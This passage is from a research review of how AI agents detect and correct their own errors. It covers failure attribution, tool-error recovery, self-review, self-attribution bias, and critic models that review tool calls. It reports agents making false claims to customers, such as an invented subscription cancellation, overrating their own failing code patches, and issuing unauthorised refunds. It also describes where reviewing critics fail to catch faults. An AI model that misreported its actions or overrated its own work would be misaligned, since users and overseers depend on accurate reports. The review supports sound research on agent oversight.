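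*FALAT* (2026) instead searches for the error by tracing how steps depend on one another. The table shows how often each system identified the exact step with the error in Who&When, compared with a strong model that just read the run. *FALAT* and Qi and colleagues ran separate tests, so comparing each system with its own baseline is safer than comparing results across the two tests.

| Method | Automatically generated systems | Hand-built system |
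|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 reads the run | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| *FALAT* | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 reads the run | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| TRAJDEBUG | 48.4% | 22.4% |

Runs in the first column average about 9 steps and those in the second about 52, so a guess is much more likely to be right in the first. TRAJDEBUG's apparent disadvantage on the hand-built system is only three runs out of 58. Across seven sets of failures, TRAJDEBUG averaged 34.1% accuracy. The model it uses, Qwen3-235B, averaged 25.7% when it read the runs directly, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 31.3% the same way. A better model can therefore provide most of the advantage of a specialised system, and even the best result is wrong about two times in three.

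A diagnosis can still be useful if it identifies the wrong step, because a neighbouring step often has the same cause. Qi and colleagues had an agent running on GLM-5.1 retry the tasks it had failed, this time with a diagnosis. Its success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9% with TRAJDEBUG's diagnosis, to 87.3% when a model simply named the critical step and wrote feedback, and to 85.3% with a general reflection on the run. Part of each gain probably came from the second attempt itself, since the agent retried only failed tasks and there was no comparison with a plain retry. The method also required knowing which runs had failed. Better diagnosis added up to 3.6 points over general reflection, which is the clearest result.

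### Diagnosing a single tool call

The problem is easier when the mistake can only be in the latest call. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) showed models the first few steps of a task, sometimes with a mistake in the last step, such as the wrong tool, an invented tool or a wrong argument. The models had to say whether there was an error, name its type and correct the call.

| Model | Detected whether there was an error | Named its type | Gave the right arguments |
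|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.7% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 81.6% | 55.7% | 77.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.1% | 52.8% | 77.6% |

These models are old, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern is interesting. Qwen named the type of error in barely half of the cases and still produced the right arguments in more than three-quarters. A model can often repair a call by working out the correct version from the task, without explaining what was wrong with the old one. This method is less useful for writing a lesson for another attempt, because the lesson has to explain the error.

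The models had more trouble with faults outside their control, such as timeouts. The correct response in the benchmark was to retry the failed call a limited number of times, then skip the step or stop. GPT-4o scored 92.1% on stopping but only 21.0% on retrying.

Training can teach a model such responses. Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, inserted tool failures into recorded tasks and had GPT-5 write suitable recoveries, which produced more than 50,000 training examples. The training objective was

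*L* = *L*₁ + λ*L*₂,

where *L*₁ is the ordinary penalty for failing to predict the example text, *L*₂ is the same penalty for the recovery steps alone, and λ sets how much extra weight those steps get. When a tool fails in use, PALADIN also searches a list of about 55 known failures for the closest match and applies the recovery listed there.

For Gemma 3 12B, the share of failures the agent recovered from rose from 23.75% to 89.68%. (The abstract also gives the second figure as 89.86%, apparently a typo.) Without the list, the trained model recovered from 61.4% of failures, so training accounts for roughly 38 points of the improvement and the list for another 28.

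These figures probably overstate how well the method works. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries that PALADIN learned from, simulated the tools and graded the results. Vuddanti and colleagues report the same recovery rates for unfamiliar errors as for the main test, which makes it hard to tell how well PALADIN's recovery skill transfers to them. The version of CRITIC that scored 76.3% in the comparison was only an imitation, and it received the recovery instructions 70% of the time.

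### General reflection or targeted help?

With a reflection prompt, the model looks for any kind of error, whereas FAMA targets the mistakes that a particular agent tends to make. Models sort the agent's failed runs into four types, such as breaking a company rule or stopping too early, and then choose helpers to prevent the most common ones. Before the agent acts, one helper supplies the rules that apply to the current request, and another supplies earlier parts of the conversation. The agent gets this information without having to fail first.

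Saeidi and colleagues compared FAMA with general self-reflection and with an ordinary ReAct agent on τ-bench. These are the success rates for a single run:

| Agent's model | Retail: ReAct | Retail: reflection | Retail: FAMA | Airline: ReAct | Airline: reflection | Airline: FAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17.2% | 31.3% | 34.6% | 32.0% | 33.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.2% | 32.1% | 37.9% | 18.4% | 21.2% | 36.8% |
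| Qwen3-32B | 38.0% | 26.7% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 25.2% | 26.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43.5% | 42.9% | 44.2% | 24.4% | 28.0% | 29.2% |

FAMA beat reflection in all eight comparisons. Reflection beat the ordinary agent in five, but lowered Qwen3-32B's retail score by more than 11 points. In five of the eight comparisons, reflection also made the agent less likely to solve a task in all five of its runs.

The comparison favours FAMA in two ways. Its helpers ran on the 72-billion-parameter model even when the agent had only 4 billion parameters. They were also chosen based on failures on the benchmark's own tasks, so FAMA's advantage could shrink on new tasks. Still, the results give little reason to expect that a general instruction to reflect will help every agent.

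### The risks of trying again

An agent can keep trying without changing anything that matters. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists repeated actions and ignored tool feedback among the recurring faults that Bouzenia and colleagues found in 120 agent trajectories. Reflection doesn't always break such a loop. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Shinn and colleagues stopped their experiment after four attempts at 100 shopping requests because the agent wasn't improving and its lessons weren't helpful. A harness can detect repetition with little computation by using their ALFWorld rule, which looks for the same action followed by the same response. That rule wouldn't have caught the agent that kept adding new contact details for Frank, and only a cap on retries would have stopped it.

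Extra attempts take time and money even when they help. CRITIC got most of its benefit from the first two or three rounds of revision. PALADIN's Gemma agent took about 3.2 steps per task instead of 2.1, and FAMA's helpers increased token use by roughly 30%.

The extra tokens may also bring no improvement. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on planning tasks in which software checked every action. A memory of lessons in the style of Reflexion used 1.1 times as many tokens as plain ReAct and didn't raise any model's success rate. However, reflection had few chances to help, because the agents wrote lessons only after badly formed calls, and about two-thirds of runs on solvable tasks ended as soon as the agent tried a forbidden action, with no second attempt. The models were also older and lacked extended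 reasoning.

A wrong lesson can do more damage if the agent keeps it for other tasks. Tayal and colleagues warn that poor lessons spread mistakes and that outdated ones mislead. If the refund agent remembers that a kettle costs $34, the lesson becomes wrong when the price changes. If it remembers to split large refunds, it may overpay many customers.

Qi and colleagues tested whether lessons carry over to other tasks by collecting them from a third of their tasks and using them on the rest. Lessons based on TRAJDEBUG's diagnoses raised the average success rate from 78.2% to 83.9% and were the only ones that helped in all three sets of tasks. Lessons from general reflection slightly lowered the success rate in the retail tasks, and those from the simpler diagnosis slightly lowered it in the airline tasks. Each decline amounts to a single task, so these results don't prove that the lessons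 did harm, but the gains from the two simpler methods were just as unreliable.

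## Can a model find its own mistakes without outside evidence?

Reflexion and CRITIC usually gave the model outside feedback, such as a failed test or a search result, but agents often have none. When the refund agent drafts a plan to pay out $86, no tool has run yet and no check has failed. It could still reread the customer's message and the order record in its context and notice that only the kettle arrived cracked. Researchers use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for a model reviewing and revising its own work without new evidence.

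### Generate, critique, revise

The best-known design is Madaan and colleagues' Self-Refine, which uses a single model. The model writes an answer, gives feedback on it, and revises it based on that feedback, with a separate prompt for each step. The last two steps repeat until the model finds nothing more to change or reaches a limit. The method needs no extra training or tools.

Madaan and colleagues reported that self-critique improved output on a wide range of tasks, which is plausible for some of them. A model, like a person, can usually detect that an email is curt by rereading it. Errors in its own calculation are harder to detect, because it has just accepted the calculation as correct.

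### The 2023 test on reasoning problems

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models can correct their own mistakes on questions with definite answers. The questions included school maths problems from GSM8K and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA. A model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the right answer to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only if it was wrong. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

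| Model and test | First answer | Revised, stopping once right | Revised, no outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

These models are now outdated, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Some of the changes were also small. GPT-3.5 solved about 16 fewer of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, and GPT-4 solved 13 fewer in a sample of 200. The experiment still matters because it showed how much of the apparent benefit came from the stopping rule.

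Some arithmetic shows why. Let *a* be the accuracy of the first answers, *s* the share of right answers that revision spoils and *f* the share of wrong answers that it fixes. Accuracy after revision is

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*f*,

which is an improvement only if

*f* / *s* > *a* / (1 − *a*).

At GPT-4's 95.5% accuracy, the right-hand side is about 21, so the model would have to fix wrong answers at about 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones to break even. If revision stops whenever the answer is right, *s* is zero and accuracy can't fall. Even a program that picked another option at random would then raise its score on a multiple-choice test.

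The wording of the review prompt probably caused some of the errors. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at $5 for four, spends $75 in 30 days. The next prompt was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that there are problems. The model then reported a mistake in its calculation and gave a wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral prompts on two other models. GPT-4 Turbo then lost only 0.5 to 1.5 points on GSM8K (one to three questions) after two rounds of self-correction, but Llama 2 still lost at least 20 points. None of the prompts improved the scores, so the experiments are better evidence that self-correction doesn't help than that it always harms. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), treats such failures as findings about specific models,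 prompts and tasks rather than proof that no model can correct itself.

### Why earlier results looked better

Huang and colleagues found three flaws in the earlier evidence for self-correction. One was using the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising, as Reflexion did in its question-answering tests. This is unrealistic because someone who already had the correct answer wouldn't need to ask the model.

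Another flaw was comparing methods that used different numbers of model calls. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers and then revise their own. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating for two rounds scored 83.0% on GSM8K, compared with 76.7% for a single answer, but the debate used nine responses. Taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%, and doing the same with only three scored 82.5%. So the debate probably helped because it worked as a kind of vote.

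The last flaw was a weak first prompt. One of Self-Refine's tasks was to write text that used all of 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that every word had to appear, but the feedback prompt included an instruction to look for missing ones. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, self-correction raised the share of words covered from 53.0% to 61.1%, using seven calls. When Huang and colleagues added the missing instruction to the first prompt, a single call covered 81.8%. Running the self-correction loop on that text lowered coverage to 75.1%.

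A fair test therefore has to give the model the full instructions on its first attempt and compare revision with other uses of the same number of calls.

### Errors in the model's own answer

A model may leave an error uncorrected because it lacks the knowledge to fix it or because it never reconsiders what it has written. To separate these causes, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, which the model then continues. A model that corrects the error only when it is in the user's message has the knowledge to fix it but doesn't apply that knowledge to its own answer.

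One question was 1 + 1. The model replied that the sum is 2 when the user's message contained the claim that it is 3, but stopped without correcting the error when the same claim was already in its own answer.

Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − *P*(right | error in the model's answer) / *P*(right | error in the user's message),

where *P* is the share of questions on which the model ends with the right answer. On very easy questions, Claude Sonnet 4 got there 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when it was in its own answer. Its blind spot on those questions was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or 57%. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

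The next table shows the average accuracy of those 14 models. The last column shows their accuracy when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's answer.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's answer | Error in model's answer, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 286 very easy questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| 1,313 school maths problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
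| 448 harder maths problems | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. The word contains no information about the errors, so the models must already have been able to fix most of them.

Tsui's explanation is the training data. People who write example answers for models tend to write polished ones, with no false starts. In five common datasets of such examples, the typical answer contained no words like "wait" or "however" that often introduce a correction. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 and 170 of them. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two datasets, the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. On the school maths problems, the model's accuracy after an error in its own answer rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Over 98% of the examples had nothing to do with maths, so the model had probably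 picked up a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematical knowledge. (Its accuracy on errors in the user's message fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which accounts for a little of the shrinkage.)

Evidence from the internal activations of two small models supports the same conclusion. Tsui measured how the activations differed depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's answer, then shifted them towards the "user's message" pattern while the error was still in the model's answer. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

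The 64.5% shows how rarely the models reconsidered their own answers without being prompted. A user's message always calls for a reply, but nobody asked the models to review their answers, so the figure doesn't measure how well they would do in a Self-Refine loop. Tsui also warns that it doesn't estimate how often models miss errors in normal use, because the errors were planted. Three small models fixed only 4.3% to 10.8% of the real errors they had made and left uncorrected when those errors were presented as someone else's. For real mistakes by small models, missing knowledge may matter more than the blind spot.

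Every answer in the benchmark used to test "Wait" contains an error, so it can't measure how often the word would make a model abandon a correct answer. Huang and colleagues' experiments suggest that this is the main risk. The harness also can't always add "Wait", because many commercial services don't let it write part of the model's answer.

### Does a model rate its own code too highly?

Coding agents often have to judge work they have just finished, such as when deciding whether a patch is ready. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether that judgement depends on where the work appears in the conversation. GPT-5 wrote patches for SWE-bench problems and rated how likely each one was to be correct. The researchers then ran the projects' tests to see which patches worked.

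| Where the patch appeared | AUROC for telling passing from failing patches |
|---|---|
| In a user's message, in a fresh context | 0.99 |
| In the model's previous turn | 0.92 |
| In the same turn as the rating | 0.89 |

The chance that GPT-5 rated a random failing patch above a random passing one rose from about 1% to about 11%. Its ratings rose mainly for its failing patches and changed less for the passing ones. An agent that uses such a rating to decide whether to keep working would stop too early, and more often on the patches that need more work.

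An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a judgement made without running the code, and other sets of patches could well be harder to judge. The gap between the formats is more informative than the scores.

The bias was strongest when a model rated work it had really produced, so the format alone doesn't explain the gap. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the patch appeared in what looked like Claude's own earlier turn. Developers who test a self-review step on stored patches from another model will therefore overestimate how well it will work in use.

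Telling models who wrote the code made little difference when Khullar and colleagues asked them to rate how dangerous a patch was. They didn't test this on ratings of correctness. A model's average rating typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer on the same type of task didn't consistently reduce the bias either. An instruction to "review this as if someone else had written it" is therefore unlikely to help much, but moving the patch to a fresh session might.

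This only partly fits Tsui's results. In both studies, models were worse at catching an error in their own turn than in a user's message. But Tsui found a large effect with errors the models hadn't made, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that the bias in rating code often disappeared when another model had written the code. This may be because Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a rating. That request, like "Wait", may be enough to make a model reconsider text it didn't write, but not to overcome whatever led it to write a faulty patch.

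### Repairs that nobody asked for

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, are more optimistic. They had a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then changed one number, operator or phrase, and the first model continued from the altered text as if it were its own. No prompt mentioned an error. The figures are for GSM8K.

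| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% |

In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times the normal rate of $10 for overtime. The altered text used 1.5 instead and gave the overtime rate as $15. Continuing from that text, Llama 3.3 pointed out that the problem gives 1.2 and corrected the rate to $12. Models sometimes corrected an error without mentioning it. After a planted claim that a carton of ice cream holds 20 servings, two of the smaller models simply divided by the correct number, 15.

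Silver and colleagues conclude that models may correct themselves more often than people think. Excluding DeepSeek R1, though, accuracy fell by 61.6 points on average, so a fair summary would be that models of that time sometimes corrected themselves. The study's data don't conflict much with Tsui's, but Silver and colleagues emphasise the repairs, while Tsui emphasises the missed errors. After a planted error in a GSM8K problem, Llama 3.3 reached the right answer 43.1% of the time in Silver's study and 27.5% in Tsui's. Qwen 2.5 72B did so 41.8% of the time in Silver's study and 58.0% in Tsui's.

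The planted errors were probably easier to spot than natural ones, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. In the overtime and ice cream examples, the altered number contradicted the text of the problem, so the model only had to reread the question. Similarly, the refund agent could spot the error in its plan to pay $86 by rereading the customer's message, which mentions only the kettle. The error would be harder to spot if the message were ambiguous.

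### Which tasks benefit from a second look?

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, ran self-correction on several kinds of task with five newer models. Their clearest success was SAT, a type of logic puzzle in which the solver has to set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. The table compares it with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. (Gemini Pro means Gemini 3 Pro for the puzzles and 2.5 Pro for the exam.)

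| Model | SAT: first answer | SAT: revised | Exam: first answer | Exam: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 9.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 13.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 16.5% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 34.2% | 35.4% |

On SAT, revision changed right answers to wrong ones in at most 2.1% of all puzzles for any model. On the exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected its answer to 10.6% of the questions but changed a right answer to a wrong one on 9.3%, so its net gain was small even though many answers changed. It lost more than a quarter of the answers it had originally got right.

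These gains should be treated with some caution because the study may have two of the flaws that Huang and colleagues described. Stav and colleagues didn't compare self-correction with a majority vote or any other use of the extra calls. Their first prompt for one set of reasoning tasks also asked only for a short answer, while the later prompts asked the model to examine its reasoning. On SAT, only the review prompt told the model to test each clause in turn. But these flaws don't easily explain why the models spoiled so few correct answers on SAT. Models that merely tried the puzzle again would have lost more of their correct answers, so they probably did recognise a correct solution when they checked one.

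The same pattern appeared across 23 smaller reasoning tasks. Two judge models rated how easy each task's answers were to check and how much reasoning the task required. Average gains correlated with both ratings, at 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning. Accuracy rose by 16.2 points on logic grid puzzles and fell by 4.3 points on film recommendations. Ease of checking doesn't fully explain the gains, though, since the task rated easiest to check, which involves matching brackets, gained only 3.1 points.

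Some models also revise for no good reason. In Codenames, a game where one player gives a one-word clue to help another find certain words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A harness can easily track how often an agent changes its answer after a review. A rate close to 100% suggests that the model is reacting to the request for a review rather than to an error in the answer.

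### What still holds for reasoning models?

Reasoning models do much of their self-correction before answering, and they largely lack Tsui's blind spot. DeepSeek V3, which lacks reasoning training, averaged 56.7% after an error in its own answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 averaged 90.8%, and V3 reached 90.2% with an added "Wait". Some reasoning models did slightly better with errors in their own answers than with the same errors in a user's message.

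The blind spot can return if the harness turns reasoning off, which some developers do to save time and money. After an error in its own answer, Qwen3-32B averaged 89.4% with reasoning and 4.5% without.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that asking a reasoning model to review its answer measures what explicit revision adds to the deliberation the model has already done, and doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning training. In Stav and colleagues' tests, the strongest model gained little from the extra review. On the open-ended reasoning tasks, Gemini 3 Pro went from 80.9% to 82.3%, while DeepSeek V3.1 went from 35.3% to 47.0%. The break-even formula predicts roughly this pattern, because a model that is usually right has few errors to fix and many correct answers that it could make wrong.

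GPT-5, a reasoning model, also tended to overrate its own work. So reasoning training seems to have fixed models' failure to reconsider an answer in progress, but not their leniency towards finished work. The strongest models in these studies date from 2025, and newer ones may be less lenient. The tests were also short, and Khullar and colleagues didn't study long runs, in which an agent may have built dozens of steps on the work it is judging.

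### When is checking easier than solving?

If a model can recognise a right answer, why doesn't it give that answer the first time? For some tasks, there's a good reason: checking takes less work than solving. SAT is the standard example. Take the formula

(*x* or *y*) and (not *x* or *z*) and (not *y* or not *z*).

To check the proposal that *x* and *z* are true and *y* is false, the model only has to go through the three clauses once. Finding a solution may require trying many of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of values for *n* variables, and 20 variables have more than a million. A model can easily make a mistake during a long search and then catch it in a short check, because the check doesn't repeat the search.

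Many agent tasks are easier to check than to do. Planning a trip that meets six conditions is hard, but checking a finished plan against them is easy. The refund agent has even less to check, since it only has to compare the item in the complaint with the items in the refund.

The advantage disappears if the check relies on the same false assumption as the answer. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that the shop refunds the whole order whenever one item arrives damaged. It reviews its plan, adds $34 and $52, gets $86 and approves the refund. The arithmetic is correct, but the review never tests the assumption about the refund policy. A SAT puzzle avoids this problem because it contains all the rules that its solution must satisfy. A film recommendation has no such rules, so the model has to judge its answer by the same preferences that produced it.

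Repeating the review doesn't help with a false belief either. Suppose 10% of the agent's refund plans are wrong, 6% because of random slips and 4% because it misunderstands the policy. If each review catches half of the remaining slips and spoils nothing, the error rate after *k* reviews is

4% + 6% × (½)ᵏ.

That gives 7% after one review, 5.5% after two and 4.75% after three, but never less than 4%. A majority vote has the same limit if every copy of the model misunderstands the policy. Cai and colleagues write that more sampling may reduce random variation but leave a shared systematic error unchanged.

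Self-correction tends to work best on tasks with explicit rules, which software can often test more reliably than the model can. For example, a few lines of code can check any SAT solution without error. The model's own review is most needed when nobody can write the rule down, but that is also when it is most likely to repeat the original misunderstanding. Adding the shop's written refund policy to the refund agent's context would probably help more than having the agent review its plan again.

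## What does a separate critic model check, and how well?

A critic is a separate model call that only judges the agent's work. It can use the agent's own model or a different one, but it has its own prompt and didn't write the plan it is judging. If that prompt includes the shop's refund policy, the critic is more likely than the agent's own review to catch the false assumption that the shop refunds whole orders.

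Critics differ in when they act, what they see and what they return. The timing limits what a warning can still prevent.

| When the critic acts | What it can prevent in the refund case | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before each tool call | The $86 payment | It delays every call and can't see the result |
| After every step, or every few steps | Further work based on the mistake | The payment may already have gone out |
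| At the end | A wrong final message to the customer | Every action has already taken effect |

A critic may be given only the customer's request and the agent's reply, the whole trajectory, or access to the live environment as well. Suppose the agent replies that a refund is on its way. A critic with only the request and reply can't detect that the agent sent $86. One with the trajectory can find the payment request, and one with access to the payment system can also check whether the money left.

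The critic can return a verdict, a score or advice. The harness can use a verdict to block a call, or scores to choose between several attempts. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses numerical scores for actions or whole trajectories. According to *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), many of those scores were tightly clustered, with little difference between the best two attempts. The agent can act on advice, but bad advice can spoil a run that was going well.

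### Reviewing a call before it runs

Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026), in *Reinforced Agent*, tested a critic of the first kind at Apple. Their review loop works like this:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, and the harness holds it back.
2. The reviewer reads the conversation and the proposed call. It returns its reasoning, a short message and a verdict on whether the call contains an error.
3. If the reviewer finds an error, the harness adds the message to the agent's context, and the agent revises the call.
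4. The loop ends when the reviewer approves the call or after a set number of rounds.

In one example, a user asks about the weather in New York City and the agent requests the temperature in Celsius. The reviewer flags the unit because Fahrenheit is the default for American cities, and the agent changes it.

Ta and colleagues ran the loop on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with GPT-4o as both agent and reviewer and up to five rounds of review. These are the shares of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

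| Domain | GPT-4o alone | With the reviewer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 42.0% | 40.7% | −1.3 |
| Retail | 62.9% | 62.6% | −0.3 |
| Telecom | 41.2% | 64.0% | +22.8 |
| Average | 48.7% | 55.8% | +7.1 |

The whole improvement came from telecom. The reviewer made practically no difference in retail, which is more relevant to a shop than the average. The reviewer also increased the average run time on the benchmark from 159 to 384 seconds.

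The reviewer changed the mix of failures as well as their number. Breaches of company rules fell from 31% of failures to 18%, while verbose replies rose from 10% to 27%. If those shares apply to the average failure rates, rule breaches fell from about 16% to 8% of all runs, and verbose replies rose from about 5% to 12%.

The reviewer probably caused the extra verbosity by requiring too much. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, it often rejected a correct tool call as incomplete because the agent hadn't yet given the user an answer, even though the call hadn't run, so there was nothing to report. These rejections caused needless extra rounds in 23% of cases. Adding an instruction that a tool call is a complete response on its own cut this to 8%.

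More detailed instructions didn't always help. On τ²-bench, a prompt that stressed company rules and the conditions for each action averaged 52.9%, below the plain prompt's 55.8%. Ta and colleagues also had the agent write five candidate responses and the reviewer either pick one or score each. These methods averaged between 47.3% and 53.8%, so explaining the error worked better overall than choosing among attempts, although scoring gave the best retail result, 65.8%.

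For the leaderboard, Ta and colleagues report that the best reviewer, o3-mini, had a benefit-to-risk ratio of about 3 to 1, with "helpfulness" of 36.8% and "harmfulness" of 11.7%. These figures don't establish a net gain, because the paper defines the two terms in incompatible ways. The abstract defines helpfulness as the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer corrects, and harmfulness as the share of its correct responses that the reviewer spoils. The section on metrics defines both as shares of all test cases.

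Neither definition fits the accuracy figures. GPT-4o alone was wrong in no more than about 15% of cases in any category, so the reviewer can't have corrected errors in 36.8% of all cases. GPT-4o was right 90.9% of the time on the main tasks, so under the abstract's definition, the break-even formula for self-correction gives a required ratio of about 10 to 1. A 3 to 1 ratio would then have lowered accuracy by about seven points, but accuracy rose to 91.8%. The ratio may come from a different set of cases, and the accuracy figures are better evidence.

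### Which calls are worth reviewing?

A reviewer may help with some kinds of call and waste time on others. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Intervene*. Their harness reviewed each proposed tool call with probability one half and otherwise ran it directly. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed calls of a given type shows how review affects the final result, including any effect on the agent's later actions.

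GPT-6 Luna reviewed two weaker agents, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5, on retail tasks. For GPT-5 nano, review increased the chance of success for both calls that read data and calls that changed it. Review clearly helped with order cancellations and item changes, but the result for payment changes was inconclusive. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing calls that read data had almost no effect on average, but reviewing lookups of account details helped.

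An average over a broad category of calls can hide the ones that most need review. In ToolSandbox, which simulates a phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls about time and calculations raised its score by 1.8 points, but this gain is uncertain. For the one tool that builds a timestamp from a date and time, the gain was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6).

Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The ToolSandbox analysis used a separate 95% interval for each of 49 groups of calls, so two or three groups would appear to show an effect even if review did nothing. The retail finding has better support. Sawarni and colleagues also tested nine policies for GPT-5 nano that each reviewed only one kind of call. With 456 runs per policy, the estimated gain was positive for all nine.

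These retail results are more encouraging than Apple's, perhaps partly because the reviewer here was much stronger than the agents, while in Apple's tests GPT-4o reviewed calls made by the same model.

### What does the critic need to see?

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested critics on a simulated customer support refund desk. A fixed script produced correct runs in which the agent verified the customer, looked up the order, read the refund policy and checked eligibility. The agent then refunded the permitted amount or passed the case to a person, and replied to the customer. Software planted a single fault in a correct run and replayed the run so that the tools responded to the changed calls. The test set had 300 faulty runs and 100 correct ones.

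Because every faulty run comes from a clean one, Mohammadi can compare how often a critic flags each version:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

A critic that flags 76% of faulty runs hasn't detected the fault if it also flags 76% of the clean originals, because Δ, the difference between the two rates, is zero.

The table shows two critics that used the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5. One saw only the request and the final reply. The other saw the full trajectory and was told to check each step.

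| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply only: flagged | Reply only: Δ | Every step: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 0 | 100% |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | No | 76% | 0 | 100% |
| Stops before resolving the case | Yes | 100% | 66 points | 96% |
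| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 16 points | 18% |

The reply-only critic can't tell a faulty run from a clean one if the fault leaves the reply unchanged, because it gets the same text for both. It still flagged many of these faults because it flagged 33% of clean runs. Most of those false alarms involved refunds. It rejected 13 of 17 clean full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent passed on a case because the deadline had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The two faults it seemed to catch most often could occur only in refund cases.

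Its apparent detection rate was also unstable. When Mohammadi reran it on a newer version of the software that runs the model, it flagged the four faults that don't change the reply only 20% to 26% of the time, and Δ was still zero.

The critic that checked every step caught all 200 of those faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs in daily use were faulty, about 40% of its flags would be wrong.

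Part of its success came from the instructions. In a follow-up, a critic saw all the steps but was told to judge only whether the reply was right. On faults that didn't change the reply, Δ fell from 100 to 69 points. The critic still caught every refund that was unauthorised or lacked an eligibility check, but it missed most of the repeated lookups. The critic that saw only the reply did no better when told to check each step, because it had no steps to check.

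### The promise that nobody checked

The step-checking critic did badly at catching invented promises, even though they are visible in the agent's reply. In one run, the agent told the customer, "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." No tool result mentioned a subscription. The critic checked all six steps, found that each followed the procedure, and approved the run with 92% confidence.

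Mohammadi used four invented sentences. The critic caught the one about a voucher all 8 times but the other three only once in 42 runs, so the 18% detection rate depends heavily on the wording. In at least 11 of the 41 misses, the critic mentioned the invented promise in its explanation and accepted it. The misses occurred even though the critic's prompt included the rule that a reply may state only what the tool results support.

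Ordinary code didn't fill this gap either. Eight rules caught every fault of four types at no cost. They missed all the repeated lookups because no rule required the steps to be in a fixed order, and all the invented promises because no rule checked the reply. A separate check that compares each claim in the reply with the tool results might do better, though Mohammadi didn't test one.

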